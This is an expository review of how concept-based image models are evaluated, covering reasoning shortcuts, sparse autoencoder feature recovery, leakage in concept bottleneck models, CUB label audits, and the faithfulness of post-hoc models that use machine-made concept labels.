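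Later work on these tasks has improved the concepts with very few labels. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) give their system one labelled image of each concept, plus altered copies of it. During training, the system favours readings that both satisfy the rule and resemble the labelled images. Soft grounding, an earlier method, also searches for readings that satisfy the rule but has no labelled images. On MNAdd-EvenOdd, soft grounding identified 27% of the digits correctly and the new system identified 96%, averaged over ten runs. They didn't run soft grounding on Kand-Logic, where their system identified about 90% of the shapes and colours and 82% of the labels.

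Much of the result is due to the labelled images, which Galván-López and colleagues took from *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025). Andolfi and Giunchiglia count 49 distinct shortcuts in MNAdd-EvenOdd. When Galván-López and colleagues reran Andolfi and Giunchiglia's older method, it averaged 85% on digits, with a standard deviation of 17 points, because some runs still ended in a shortcut. All of these images are simple, and one handwritten 3 is a better guide to other 3s than one photograph of an obstacle is to other obstacles. Galván-López and colleagues leave BDD-OIA for future work.

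They also tested small Sudoku boards with handwritten digits from 1 to 4. Soft grounding classified 76% of the boards correctly as valid or invalid but only 32% of the digits. A reader that told the four digits apart perfectly but assigned their names at random would average 25% on the digits, so some of the apparent misreading may be renaming. Renaming can't explain all the errors, because a reader that only swapped the names would have classified every board correctly.

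### Are right answers enough?

For someone who needs only the labels on Kand-Logic, CLIP is a better choice than the concept bottleneck model, as long as the rule and the kind of data stay the same. CLIP had a label F1 of 0.99, while the concept bottleneck model had the worst labels of the five models despite having the best concepts.

Bortolotti and colleagues tested what happens when the rules change. They used SDD-OIA to simulate an autonomous ambulance, with new rules for stopping and turning in an emergency, such as permission to cross red lights. A program can work out the new labels from the gold concepts, so no one has to annotate the images again. Under the new rules, DeepProbLog's average label F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.62. If it had learned the right concepts, it could have applied the new rules to them and done as well as before.

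| Model | Label F1, original rule | Label F1, changed rule | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| LTN | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| CLIP | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

The ordinary network had the best labels under the original rule but lost about half of its score under the new one, so choosing a model by its answers alone would have been a mistake. Across these five models, measured concept quality also failed to predict how well a model would do after the change. CLIP had the lowest concept F1 and still kept a label F1 of 0.81. The concept bottleneck model had the highest concept F1 and did worst under the new rule, though Bortolotti and colleagues blame its simple second stage for its weak labels under the original rule.

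TCAV may have underestimated CLIP's concepts here too. The new rule may also give the same label as the old one for many test images, in which case a model could do fairly well by repeating its old answers. Scoring only the images on which the two rules disagree would help decide between these explanations. A tester can replace DeepProbLog's rule, but CLIP's classifier has no rule to replace, and Bortolotti and colleagues don't explain how they scored such models under the new rule.

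Part of the drop could also come from unfamiliar scenes in the test set and not from the new rule. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) uses SDD-OIA with 1,000 out-of-distribution images, the same number as in the original release. It describes these as scenes with combinations of actions held out from training, and it keeps the rules fixed. Unfamiliar scenes could therefore have contributed to the drop if Bortolotti and colleagues used the same images.

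A defender of answer-only testing could also fairly reply that the changed-rule test itself scores only answers. New data can likewise expose a shortcut from answers alone. Galván-López and colleagues trained soft grounding only on pairs of digits that were both even or both odd, then tested it on pairs of one even and one odd digit. It got 5% of the sums right, so the failure was clear without digit labels.

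Chen and colleagues used the suite's generators to test vision-language models. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images with three objects, then tested it on images with more. On the XOR of handwritten bits, its accuracy fell from 99.9% with three bits to 47.9% with five, which is no better than guessing. On a simplified version of Kand-Logic, its accuracy fell only from 99.97% with three shapes to 95.3% with five, so correct answers on three shapes were a good sign that the model could handle more. But when they showed a similar model colours that were absent from training, its accuracy on this task fell from 99.97% to 79.8%.

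Answer-only tests of this type work when the tester thinks of the right change. They can't detect a shortcut that the new rule or data leaves intact, such as flipping an even number of bits in XOR. They also reveal little about which concept is wrong. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues randomly flipped gold concept values and applied the exact rule to the result. Label accuracy fell as they flipped more values, but never below the share of items whose concepts were all correct, because an exact rule always gives the correct label when the concepts are correct.

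### Planted features for sparse autoencoders

The models discussed so far work with a fixed list of concepts. Researchers who study the inside of a network often have no such list, and many use a *sparse autoencoder* to look for concepts without labels. This is a second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns each set of activations into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up one fixed direction, called a feature, for each number that isn't zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training balances accurate reconstruction against sparsity, in the hope that a few meaningful features will account for each input.

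Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the recovered features are the true ones. If two true features always occur together at equal strength, a single feature halfway between them reconstructs the activations perfectly and is sparser than the true pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* states more generally that, without further assumptions, reconstruction alone can't reliably separate features that always occur together.

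Nobody has a gold list of the features in a real network, so researchers generate artificial activations from features they choose and check whether the autoencoder finds them. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), one such benchmark, scores reconstruction and recovery separately. It measures reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 when the rebuilt activations are perfect. To measure recovery, it finds the best one-to-one matching between learned and planted features, as in the matching of concept names, and averages the cosine of the angle between the two directions in each pair. The cosine is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. A further score, uniqueness, drops when several learned features track the same planted one.

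*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a large gap between explained variance and recovery of planted features. The researchers planted 3,200 random features in activations with 100 dimensions and gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and level of sparsity. Three of the four types tested explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the planted features. The fourth, TopK, recovered them almost perfectly in one version of the data, so the task was possible. The researchers measured recovery by the cosine between each planted feature and the nearest learned one. This score needs to be compared with a baseline of about 0.35, the cosine expected by chance for the nearest of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions.

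In a smaller experiment, *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) tested autoencoders on nested features, which tend to occur together. Plascencia expected the autoencoders either to recover these features or to merge them. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of the 200 training runs produced complete recovery or merging. The typical learned feature had a cosine of 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest planted feature (roughly 45 to 60 degrees), while recovery required 0.95 (about 18 degrees). The autoencoders also used about ten times as many features per input as the true description contains. The runs cover only ten of the 165 planned combinations of settings, so other settings may produce recovery or merging.

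These results suggest that good reconstruction does not prove an autoencoder has found the true features. They are weaker evidence about any particular real network, because its activations may not be sparse sums of fixed directions. For real activations, researchers can check whether separate training runs find the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) reconstruct activations nearly as well as those trained on 500 million, but features become reliably reproducible only with more data. Features that change from run to run are poor candidates for the network's true concepts. Agreement between runs is less conclusive, because two runs can find the same wrong features.

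## Finding extra information hidden in concept scores

Concept F1 and the confusion matrix compare a model's concept values with the gold ones. But a concept bottleneck model often passes its second stage a score for each concept, such as a probability of 0.83 that the skin shows streaks. Two images that both count as "streaks present" may have scores of 0.62 and 0.97, and the second stage can use the difference. Any information about the task label that the scores carry beyond the concept values is called leakage, and neither concept F1 nor the confusion matrix can detect it.

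Leakage makes explanations misleading. A clinician who reads "streaks: present" learns the concept value, but the decision may depend on other information in the score. Leakage also weakens *interventions*, in which someone corrects a predicted concept value before the model predicts the task label. The correction is a plain yes or no, so replacing the score with it erases any other information the score contained.

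### Scores that outperform the true concepts

An early demonstration comes from Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Each item in their artificial task has two numerical features and belongs to exactly one of three concepts. The boundary between the two task labels cuts across the concepts, so knowing an item's concept helps to predict its label but doesn't settle it. A predictor that receives only the true concept can do no better than choose the more common label for each concept, which limits its expected accuracy to

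$$\sum_{c} p(c)\,\max_{y}\, p(y \mid c).$$

A network trained on the true concepts labeled 74.5% of test items correctly. Mahinpei and colleagues then trained a concept detector without showing it any task labels, and trained a second network on the detector's scores. The detector identified only 87.0% of the concepts correctly, but the second network labeled 95.9% of items correctly, 21 points more than the network trained on the true concepts.

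This is possible because each score depends on where an item lies relative to the concept's boundary. Together, the three scores describe the item's position, and a plot of them looks like a slightly distorted copy of the original two features. The second network could therefore find the label boundary almost as well as a network trained on the features themselves, which reached 99.3% accuracy. Restricting the scores to between 0 and 1 distorted the copy more, but accuracy was still 89.5%.

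The 74.5% shows that the three concepts leave a substantial part of the label unexplained. A tester without the true concepts could compare only 95.9% with 99.3%, and might conclude that the three concepts explain nearly everything about the label.

Even scores for irrelevant concepts can leak information about the label. In another experiment, the task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true concept values were the same for every image. Predictions from those values could be only 50% accurate, but predictions from the scores were 69% accurate.

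Rounding the scores to yes or no removes some of this information, but a long list of yes-or-no values can still describe an image in detail. With 100 meaningless concepts, each defined by a random cut through the space of pixel values, the true yes-or-no values predicted odd or even with 78% accuracy, and the scores for the same concepts reached 92%.

### Swapping concept detectors

A tester can look for leakage without gold concepts by exchanging parts between models. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, train several models independently on the same task and connect the concept detector of one to the label predictor of another. If *g* is a detector and *f* a label predictor, the cost of giving model *a* the detector of model *b* is

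$$\text{swap drop} = \text{Acc}(f_a \circ g_a) - \text{Acc}(f_a \circ g_b).$$

If "red" means red in both models, swapping their label predictors should barely reduce accuracy. But the swap will fail if each detector encodes information in its scores that only its own label predictor can use.

This was tested on models that sorted drawings, each showing one shape, into five classes. There were ten yes-or-no concepts: three for shape, three for colour, two for size and two for position. Each model's detector and label predictor were trained together to minimise the label error plus λ times the concept error, so a smaller λ means weaker supervision of the concepts.

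| λ | Accuracy with own detector | Accuracy with swapped detector | Agreement with gold concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

Accuracy with the model's own detector stayed near 100% throughout, so task accuracy did not reveal the problem. At the lowest λ, swapped models did about as well as guessing among five classes. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez describe the 51.6% agreement as essentially chance, but answering "absent" for all ten concepts would be right 60% of the time, because every drawing has one shape, one colour, one size and one position.

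As a remedy, they also propose training one detector with five label predictors at once and hiding a random fifth of the concept scores from each predictor. This makes a private code harder to maintain. At λ = 0.1, this method raised swapped accuracy from 26.1% to 48.6%, but agreement with the gold concepts only from 56.6% to 62.3%.

The swap test can't detect errors that all the models share. If every detector infers "red wing" from the shape of a bird's head, swapping the detectors changes nothing. This matters for CUB, a set of bird photographs that is the standard benchmark for concept bottleneck models. With λ = 1, swapping reduced accuracy on CUB by only 0.49 points, and the detectors agreed with 95.7% of the gold concept values. Whether these results show that the detectors recognised the features in each photograph depends on how the gold values were made.

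### Where accuracy on CUB comes from

CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, one crowd worker recorded which of 312 attributes, such as a curved beak, were present. The version that most researchers use keeps 112 attributes and replaces the individual records with a majority vote for each species. All photographs of a species then have the same gold concept vector, even if one shows only the head and another the whole bird.

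Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the species-level labels agree with the individual records on about 82% of photograph–concept pairs. The usual benchmark scores models against the species-level labels, so a detector that reproduced every individual record would score only about 82%, while a model that recognised the species and looked up its attributes would score 100%. The audit also found that standard models reach a concept accuracy of around 95%, which is a sign that they use cues to the species.

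Saralajew and colleagues trained three types of classifier on the individual records to estimate how much the concepts reveal about the species. The best identified 37.5% of species correctly, while reported accuracies for popular concept models exceed 70%. This is the same comparison as in the 2021 experiment, but the reference value is less certain because the crowd workers made mistakes and an image may contain gradations that a yes-or-no record omits. The researchers therefore treat the result as the centre of a rough range, not as a ceiling.

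Some of the extra accuracy comes from information that the visible scores leave out. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector of numbers and uses that vector to compute both the score a user sees and the task label. A CEM trained on the individual records identified species with 67.5% accuracy. A simple classifier given only the CEM's visible scores reached 52.2%, while one given its internal vectors reached 68.6%. A user who inspected only the scores would have missed information that added about 15 points of accuracy. For an ordinary concept bottleneck model, the corresponding gap was 1 point.

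The visible scores can also contain information about the species. To trace this information, the researchers limited how much of the photograph each score could depend on. They trained these restricted models only on the species-level concept labels, then measured how well a simple classifier could identify the species from the scores.

| Area available to each concept score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
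|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| Patch 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 43% |
| Patch 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 32% |
| Patch 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 16% |

Much of the species information in the first row apparently comes from outside the patch where the concept appears. But the smaller patches also made the concepts harder to recognise, and Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that changing the network may have altered more than the patch size. Training on the species as well as the concepts had a clearer effect. In the 33-pixel model, it raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% and lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

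A score restricted to one patch may still use the wrong patch. With species-level labels, the strongest evidence for a head concept was near the head 80% of the time, but for a body concept it was near the body only 18% of the time. The model often scored body, wing and tail concepts by inferring the species from the head. Training on the individual records reduced this bias, changing the figures to 59% for the head and 46% for the body.

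In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect with exact labels. Each image shows three playing cards, and each card is a concept. When the hands varied, tracing predictions back to pixels typically placed 70% to 80% of the positive evidence for a card on that card. When each class had one fixed hand, concept accuracy was 99.99%, but most predictions relied on the wrong parts of the image. For instance, the two and four of hearts always appeared together, so the model could predict either one from the other.

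Saralajew and colleagues accept that leakage can be harmless when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it is for CUB, and a birdwatcher who wants only the species should prefer the more accurate model. They object to crediting the concepts with that accuracy before anyone has checked where it comes from.

### Robots with a known rule

The noise in CUB's labels makes it hard to tell a faulty model from a faulty label. Skirzyński and colleagues avoid this with a generator that draws fictional robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. Seven body parts come in two versions each, and there are ten foot shapes and six hand shapes, which gives 2⁷ × 10 × 6 = 7,680 robots. In the main experiments, the type depends on the score

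$$s = 6\,(\text{closed mouth} + \text{round body} + \text{round head} + \text{antennae} + \text{triangular ears}) + 8\,(\text{pointy feet}) - 3\,(\text{knees}) - 2\,(\text{elbows}) - 16.5,$$

where each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 otherwise. The probability that a robot is a Glorp is 1/(1 + e^(−4.2*s*)). For most robots this is very close to 0 or 1. About 8% have a score of +0.5 or −0.5, and the generator gives these the likelier label 89% of the time. Somebody who knew the rule and every feature would be right about 99% of the time.

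The models don't receive the rule. Their images are only 32 pixels wide, so the detectors can't recognise some features, and they identify knees no better than chance. The training images include only six of the ten foot shapes, while the test images include all ten equally often.

The researchers compare five sets of concepts:

- *Oracle* concepts come from the rule itself and include whether the feet are pointy. Elbows are left out.
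- *Discovered* concepts are those that an annotator would list after seeing the training images. They include the six familiar foot shapes but no general concept of pointy feet.
- *Machine-labelled* concepts are the discovered ones with labels from CLIP, the image–caption model.
- *LLM-written* concepts come from a list that a language model wrote.
- *CLIP words* are single words that CLIP ranked.

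The interventions come from the gold values, a simulated expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time, and a language model that receives a larger image of the robot. For robots whose predicted type seems likely to change, the table gives the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model before correction and after each source corrects every concept.

| Concept set | Uncorrected | Gold values | Simulated expert | Language model |
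|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Discovered | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| Machine-labelled | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |
| LLM-written | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% |
| CLIP words | 74.2% | 68.4% | 58.7% | 49.9% |

An ordinary network without concepts reached 88%. The oracle model beat that by about 4 points after perfect corrections, but the model with discovered concepts stayed below 88% no matter how many concepts the researchers corrected.

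The missing concept accounts for this. If a robot has one of the four unfamiliar foot shapes, all six foot concepts are correctly marked "absent", so correcting them cannot show whether the feet are pointy. With every listed concept corrected, the model was correct on 77% of these robots and 92% of the others. Since 40% of the test robots have unfamiliar feet, the overall accuracy is about 0.4 × 77% + 0.6 × 92% = 86%. The oracle model scored 91% and 93% on the same two groups.

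Leakage could in principle make up for a missing concept. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three architectures that pass extra image information to the label predictor, including the CEM, and none outperformed the ordinary network on discovered concepts after perfect corrections. The CEM's internal vectors did contain the missing information, since a classifier trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could tell whether the feet were pointy with 99% accuracy. But classifiers trained on familiar feet were only 30% to 90% accurate on unfamiliar ones, so a label predictor trained on familiar feet would have had trouble using the information.

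Knowing the rule also helped explain why two equally accurate sources of corrections had different effects. The simulated expert and the language model each answered about 80% of concept queries correctly, but the expert's corrections brought 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have, and the language model's brought 11%. The language model did no better than chance on knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped only the answers about knees, with one correction allowed per robot, the expert's result on oracle concepts fell from 88.6% to 84.0% and the language model's rose from 83.9% to 88.5%.

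### A constraint that passes an accuracy check

Practitioners sometimes build domain knowledge into a model by restricting the weights of its label predictor, for example by requiring that a symptom never lower the probability of a disease. Skirzyński and colleagues required the weight on the concept HasKnees to be zero or positive. Someone who didn't know the rule might plausibly choose this constraint, because both types of robot can have knees and the detector can't recognise knees. The true weight is negative, so training under the constraint set the learned weight to zero.

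The constraint lowered training accuracy only from 93.0% to 91.5%, so the constrained model would pass an ordinary accuracy check. On test robots, it was more accurate than the original before interventions, because it no longer relied on a detector that was no better than chance. But correcting every concept improved its accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the original model, which ended up more accurate. The constraint is reasonable if nobody will correct the concepts, but it removes most of the benefit of an expert's corrections.

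Accuracy was also uninformative under another rule, which makes 87.5% of robots Glorps. A probabilistic version of the concept bottleneck model reached 87.5% accuracy by calling every robot a Glorp. Correcting one concept per robot to its true value left this model's accuracy at 87.5% but raised the standard model's from 83.9% to 95.2%.

### Giving a model its own answers

In the last three rows of the robot table, correcting machine-made concepts with their true values made the models less accurate, in one case reducing accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. One possible reason is that the model learned from wrong labels, so its label predictor learned to use the concept values differently. Another is that the correction erased leaked information.

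To distinguish between these explanations, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the interventions with the model's own answers. They replaced a concept's score with the standard input for "present" if its probability was at least 0.5, and with the standard input for "absent" otherwise. This doesn't change any concept's value, so any loss of accuracy must come from changing the rest of the score. The next table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, among the robots that received an intervention.

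| Concept set | Model's own answers | Gold values |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Discovered | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Machine-labelled | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| LLM-written | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| CLIP words | −5.2 | −5.2 |

The model's own answers did as much damage as the gold values did for the LLM-written concepts and the CLIP words, and about three quarters as much for the machine-labelled concepts. The researchers conclude that these models depended on leakage.

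The two zeros need careful interpretation because the first two rows use a different type of model. Its label predictor learned from yes-or-no values, so replacing a score with the model's own yes-or-no answer doesn't change the label. The model in the other rows learned from continuous scores. The CEM, which used the same design throughout, lost 16.4 points on oracle concepts when given its own answers and gained 18.0 when given gold values, so a model's own answers can cause a loss even with good concepts. The machine-made concepts differed in that true values were hardly more useful than the model's own answers, or even less useful.

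The losses could also occur because the standard inputs for "present" and "absent" are extreme scores, and the label predictor may have seen few such combinations in training. Retraining it on rounded scores would show whether rounding had removed useful information. Saralajew and colleagues fitted a new classifier to the rounded scores from a CEM on CUB. Species accuracy still fell from 52.2% to 38.8%, so rounding had removed useful information in that case.

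Two real datasets gave similar results for machine-made concepts. On Derm7pt, a set of skin images with seven concepts labelled by clinicians, correcting every concept raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% with the clinicians' labels. With labels from CLIP, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 60.0% after up to two corrections and recovered to 68.8% after all seven. On 25 species from CUB, full correction raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% with human labels and lowered it from 84.8% to 44.5% with CLIP's. The model with CLIP's labels was therefore the better choice on CUB only without correction, though the CUB results come from a single training run.

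### Small errors across 27 concepts

The Sudoku benchmark tests a different use, in which a model checks completed boards and refers doubtful ones to a person. The generator solves a set of equations to find a valid board, then makes more valid boards through changes such as swapping all the 1s and 2s. It makes invalid boards by corrupting valid ones, for example by swapping two entries. It draws each board with printed starting digits, handwritten entries and small pencil marks. The 27 concepts are the validity conditions for each row, column and block, and a board is valid only if all of them hold.

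One wrong concept is therefore enough to make a valid board look invalid. If each concept has an independent error rate of 1%, the share of valid boards that the exact rule would misjudge is

$$1 - 0.99^{27} \approx 0.24.$$

A detector that is 99% accurate on each concept would thus lead to errors on almost a quarter of valid boards.

In Skirzyński and colleagues' experiments, concept accuracy was 97.5% when the images had 50 pixels per cell and 92.3% when they had 10. If the errors were independent, about 50% and 89% of boards would contain at least one wrong concept. The measured shares were lower, at 25.4% and 58.7%, because errors cluster when one misread digit makes the concepts for its row, column and block wrong together. Applying the same formula to the 81 digits, with error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%, gives 22% and 59%, which is much closer to the measured shares. A 1.1% error rate in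 reading digits still affected more than half of the boards.

The researchers required 99% accuracy on the boards that a model judged by itself, and let it defer the rest. At the higher resolution, the concept bottleneck model judged 79.8% of boards and an ordinary network only 2.6%. They also measured the *work saved*, the share of boards judged minus the average share of concepts that a person had to check. Checking up to three concepts per deferred board raised the work saved from 79.8% to 81.9%, but checking as many as necessary lowered it to 74.5%.

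The learned rule was partly responsible. Even with all 27 concepts correct, the model remained unsure about 42% of the boards it had deferred. On average, it gave boards with two broken constraints an 89% probability of being valid, although the true rule makes them invalid. The error is understandable for a label predictor that adds up evidence, since 25 of the 27 concepts on such a board are true. A developer who knows the rule can supply it instead. In a separate test with 30% of the training labels flipped, a model with the exact rule lost no accuracy, a model with a learned rule lost about 5 points, and an ordinary network lost about 20.

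Skirzyński and colleagues intend both benchmarks to diagnose models, not to rank them. They expect a result to transfer when a real task shares the mechanism behind it. For example, the Sudoku results should apply to document checks in which every condition must hold. The accuracies and savings may be too optimistic because the tasks are simpler than real ones, and the experiments cover only some of the ways concept models can fail. The researchers therefore advise against treating a good score as evidence that a model is safe to deploy unless tests on real data support it.

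## When machine-made labels replace gold concept labels

Most image datasets have no concept labels, and hiring experts to add them is expensive. A *post-hoc concept bottleneck model* avoids this cost by adding concepts to an already trained network. The developer freezes the network and trains a small layer, usually linear, that turns its internal activations into concept scores. A classifier then predicts the task label from these scores.

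The small layer still needs examples of each concept. The developer can borrow them from another dataset, such as Broden, whose images come with concept labels, by training a classifier to recognise, say, stripes in Broden and then applying it to the images of the task. Alternatively, the developer can use *surrogate labels*, which are concept labels that another model produces. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), the surrogate label is the similarity between CLIP's encoding of the image and its encoding of the concept's name. *VLG-CBM* (2024) uses Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text descriptions, and counts a concept as present if the detector finds it in the image with enough confidence.

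The robot experiments showed that true corrections can harm a model with machine-labelled concepts. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) test the concept scores directly. They call the small layer that produces these scores faithful if the scores match the true concepts on the task's own images as closely as possible.

### Why meaningless concepts can predict well

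Suppose a network has hundreds of activations, but they vary in only two independent ways, with strengths *z*₁ and *z*₂. Two "concepts" with arbitrary weights might have the scores

$$s_1 = z_1 + 2z_2, \qquad s_2 = 3z_1 - z_2.$$

Neither score means anything, but together they determine both strengths, since *z*₁ = (*s*₁ + 2*s*₂)/7 and *z*₂ = (3*s*₁ − *s*₂)/7. A classifier that receives the scores can therefore recover the activations and make the same predictions as the original network.

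Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the general case under three assumptions:

- The activations *a* lie in an *m*-dimensional subspace, so *a* = *Uz*, where the columns of *U* are *m* perpendicular directions of length 1.
- The original classifier is linear. It multiplies *a* by a weight matrix *W* and converts the results to class probabilities with the softmax function.
- The *K* concept scores are *c* = σ(*Pa*), where *P* contains random weights from a normal distribution, σ is an invertible function, and *K* is at least *m*.

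Undoing σ gives σ⁻¹(*c*) = *PUz*. With probability 1, the random matrix *PU* has *m* independent columns, so this equation has exactly one solution for *z*. The activations are then

$$a = U(PU)^{\dagger}\,\sigma^{-1}(c),$$

where † denotes the pseudoinverse, which solves such equations. Applying *W* and softmax to the recovered activations reproduces the original predictions exactly. If σ leaves its input unchanged, all of this takes only a linear classifier, the usual choice for the second stage.

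Real activations are more likely to lie near a curved surface than in a flat subspace. For such surfaces, a related theorem guarantees that enough random projections preserve distances with high probability. The number needed grows linearly with *m* but only logarithmically with the number of activations. Recovering the activations from these projections may require a nonlinear classifier, however. *VLG-CBM* gives a weaker guarantee that does not assume a subspace. The expected error of a linear predictor on random concepts falls linearly as the number of concepts grows, and reaches zero once there are as many concepts as activations.

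Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They froze random concept weights and trained only the final classifier. As they added concepts, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck, and the error in reconstructing the activations fell. Models with concepts from Broden, CLIP or Grounding DINO were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random concepts. Accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the named concepts were meaningful, although this result doesn't prove that they were meaningless.

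In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) note that the original versions of three concept bottleneck methods used between 370 and more than 2,000 concepts for the CUB bird photographs. Language models wrote the concepts, which included "a trackpad or mouse" and "a loud, high-pitched song". When Debole and colleagues gave the methods the 112 gold concepts instead, label accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported. They suggest that a longer list preserves more information about the label even if its concepts mean nothing, which is a reason to distrust long lists.

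A short list of concepts can also reveal the class label if the labelling procedure uses that label. VLG-CBM assigns a list of concepts to each class and checks each training image only for the concepts on its class's list. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) kept this procedure but replaced the concept names with random text, and gives examples in which the model still predicted the right class from just one or two concepts.

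### Applying the correct rule to the predicted concepts

To compare the scores with true concepts, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects that each have a shape, a colour and a texture. The frozen network had been trained on images with several objects. In the new task, each image shows one object, such as a red striped square, and random guessing would be right one time in 36.

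Each set of concept scores was tested with two classifiers. The learned classifier was trained on the scores, so it could adapt to whatever they represented. The *oracle classifier* applied the correct rule for combining true concepts into a class, so it worked only if the score for "red" indicated red.

| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, learned classifier | Task accuracy, oracle classifier |
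|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, gold labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, gold labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, CLIP labels | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, DINOv3 labels | 58% | 100% | 78% |
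| Task images, Grounding DINO labels | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned classifier was almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy did not show any of the failures. The abstract patterns are the out-of-distribution case, where a concept such as "striped" has the same name but looks quite different. With Grounding DINO's labels, the oracle classifier did little better than guessing.

Concept accuracy is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If the 36 classes are all the combinations of three attributes, there must be at least ten concepts, and each image shows only three of them. A detector that always answered "absent" would then be right at least 70% of the time, so Grounding DINO's 85% is less impressive than it looks, especially since the oracle needs the shape, colour and texture all to be right.

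The second row has the opposite pattern, with a concept accuracy of 70% and an oracle accuracy of 99%. Its concept directions were almost the same as those learned from gold labels on the task images (a cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.47 for the abstract patterns). Training on several objects probably moved the cut-off between "present" and "absent" without much changing which colour or shape scored highest. A tester who looked only at yes-or-no values would have rejected concepts that needed little more than a new cut-off.

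The oracle test doesn't measure leakage. In the first row the concepts were perfect, but a standard leakage measure still showed that the learned classifier used extra information in the scores.

### Estimating the damage from a different dataset

A developer who borrows concepts from another dataset usually has no gold labels with which to run the oracle test. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose an estimate based on a known bound:

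$$\text{error}_{\text{task}} \le \text{error}_{\text{source}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{d} + \Omega + \lambda.$$

The two errors are the concept detectors' error on the task's images and their error on the borrowed images. The term *d̂* measures how different the two sets of images are, Ω accounts for limited data, and λ is the lowest combined error a single detector can achieve on both sets.

To estimate *d̂*, the developer trains another classifier to tell from the activations which set an image belongs to. If this classifier's error rate is ε, *d̂* is about 2(1 − 2ε). When the sets are indistinguishable, ε is 0.5 and *d̂* is 0. An error rate of 10% gives a *d̂* of 1.6.

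Across pairs of the four Elements image sets, this estimate correlated above 0.9 with the actual change in concept error. For Broden and CUB, the correlation was above 0.85. The estimate is useful because it doesn't require gold concept labels for the task, although the researchers needed such labels to show that it works. Their test on CUB also used the labels to pick bird photographs without a given concept as negative examples, which a developer with no labels couldn't do.

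The estimate treats λ as negligible, which is reasonable only if a concept means the same thing in both datasets. To compare Broden with CUB, the researchers matched "beak" to "bill", which is safe, and "body" to "upperparts", which is less safe. The classifier that separates the datasets would not detect a difference in meaning.

### Random and systematic label errors

Surrogate labels avoid the change of dataset because the other model labels the task's own images. Their errors do different amounts of harm depending on whether they follow a pattern. For one concept, let *c\** be the gold label, *c̃* the surrogate label, *ĉ* the trained detector's prediction and *f*ⱼ the *j*-th activation. When a linear detector with a standard loss has fitted the surrogate labels as well as it can, the average of (*ĉ* − *c̃*)*f*ⱼ is zero for every activation. Since *ĉ* − *c\** = (*ĉ* − *c̃*) + (*c̃* − *c\**),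 it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat{c} - c^*)\,f_j] = \mathbb{E}[(\tilde{c} - c^*)\,f_j].$$

If the right-hand side is zero for every activation, the detector is also the best linear detector for the gold labels. This happens if the surrogate labels are correct, or if their errors average to zero and are uncorrelated with the activations. Schmalwasser and colleagues describe a labelling model that reports a boat whenever it detects water. These errors are correlated with the activations for water, so the detector learns to treat water as evidence of a boat, and adding more images of the same kind won't correct this mistake.

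On Elements, the errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO correlated significantly with the activations. The researchers found no such pattern when they flipped 40% of the gold labels at random. This fits the table, in which 25% random noise reduced oracle accuracy by only 2 points.

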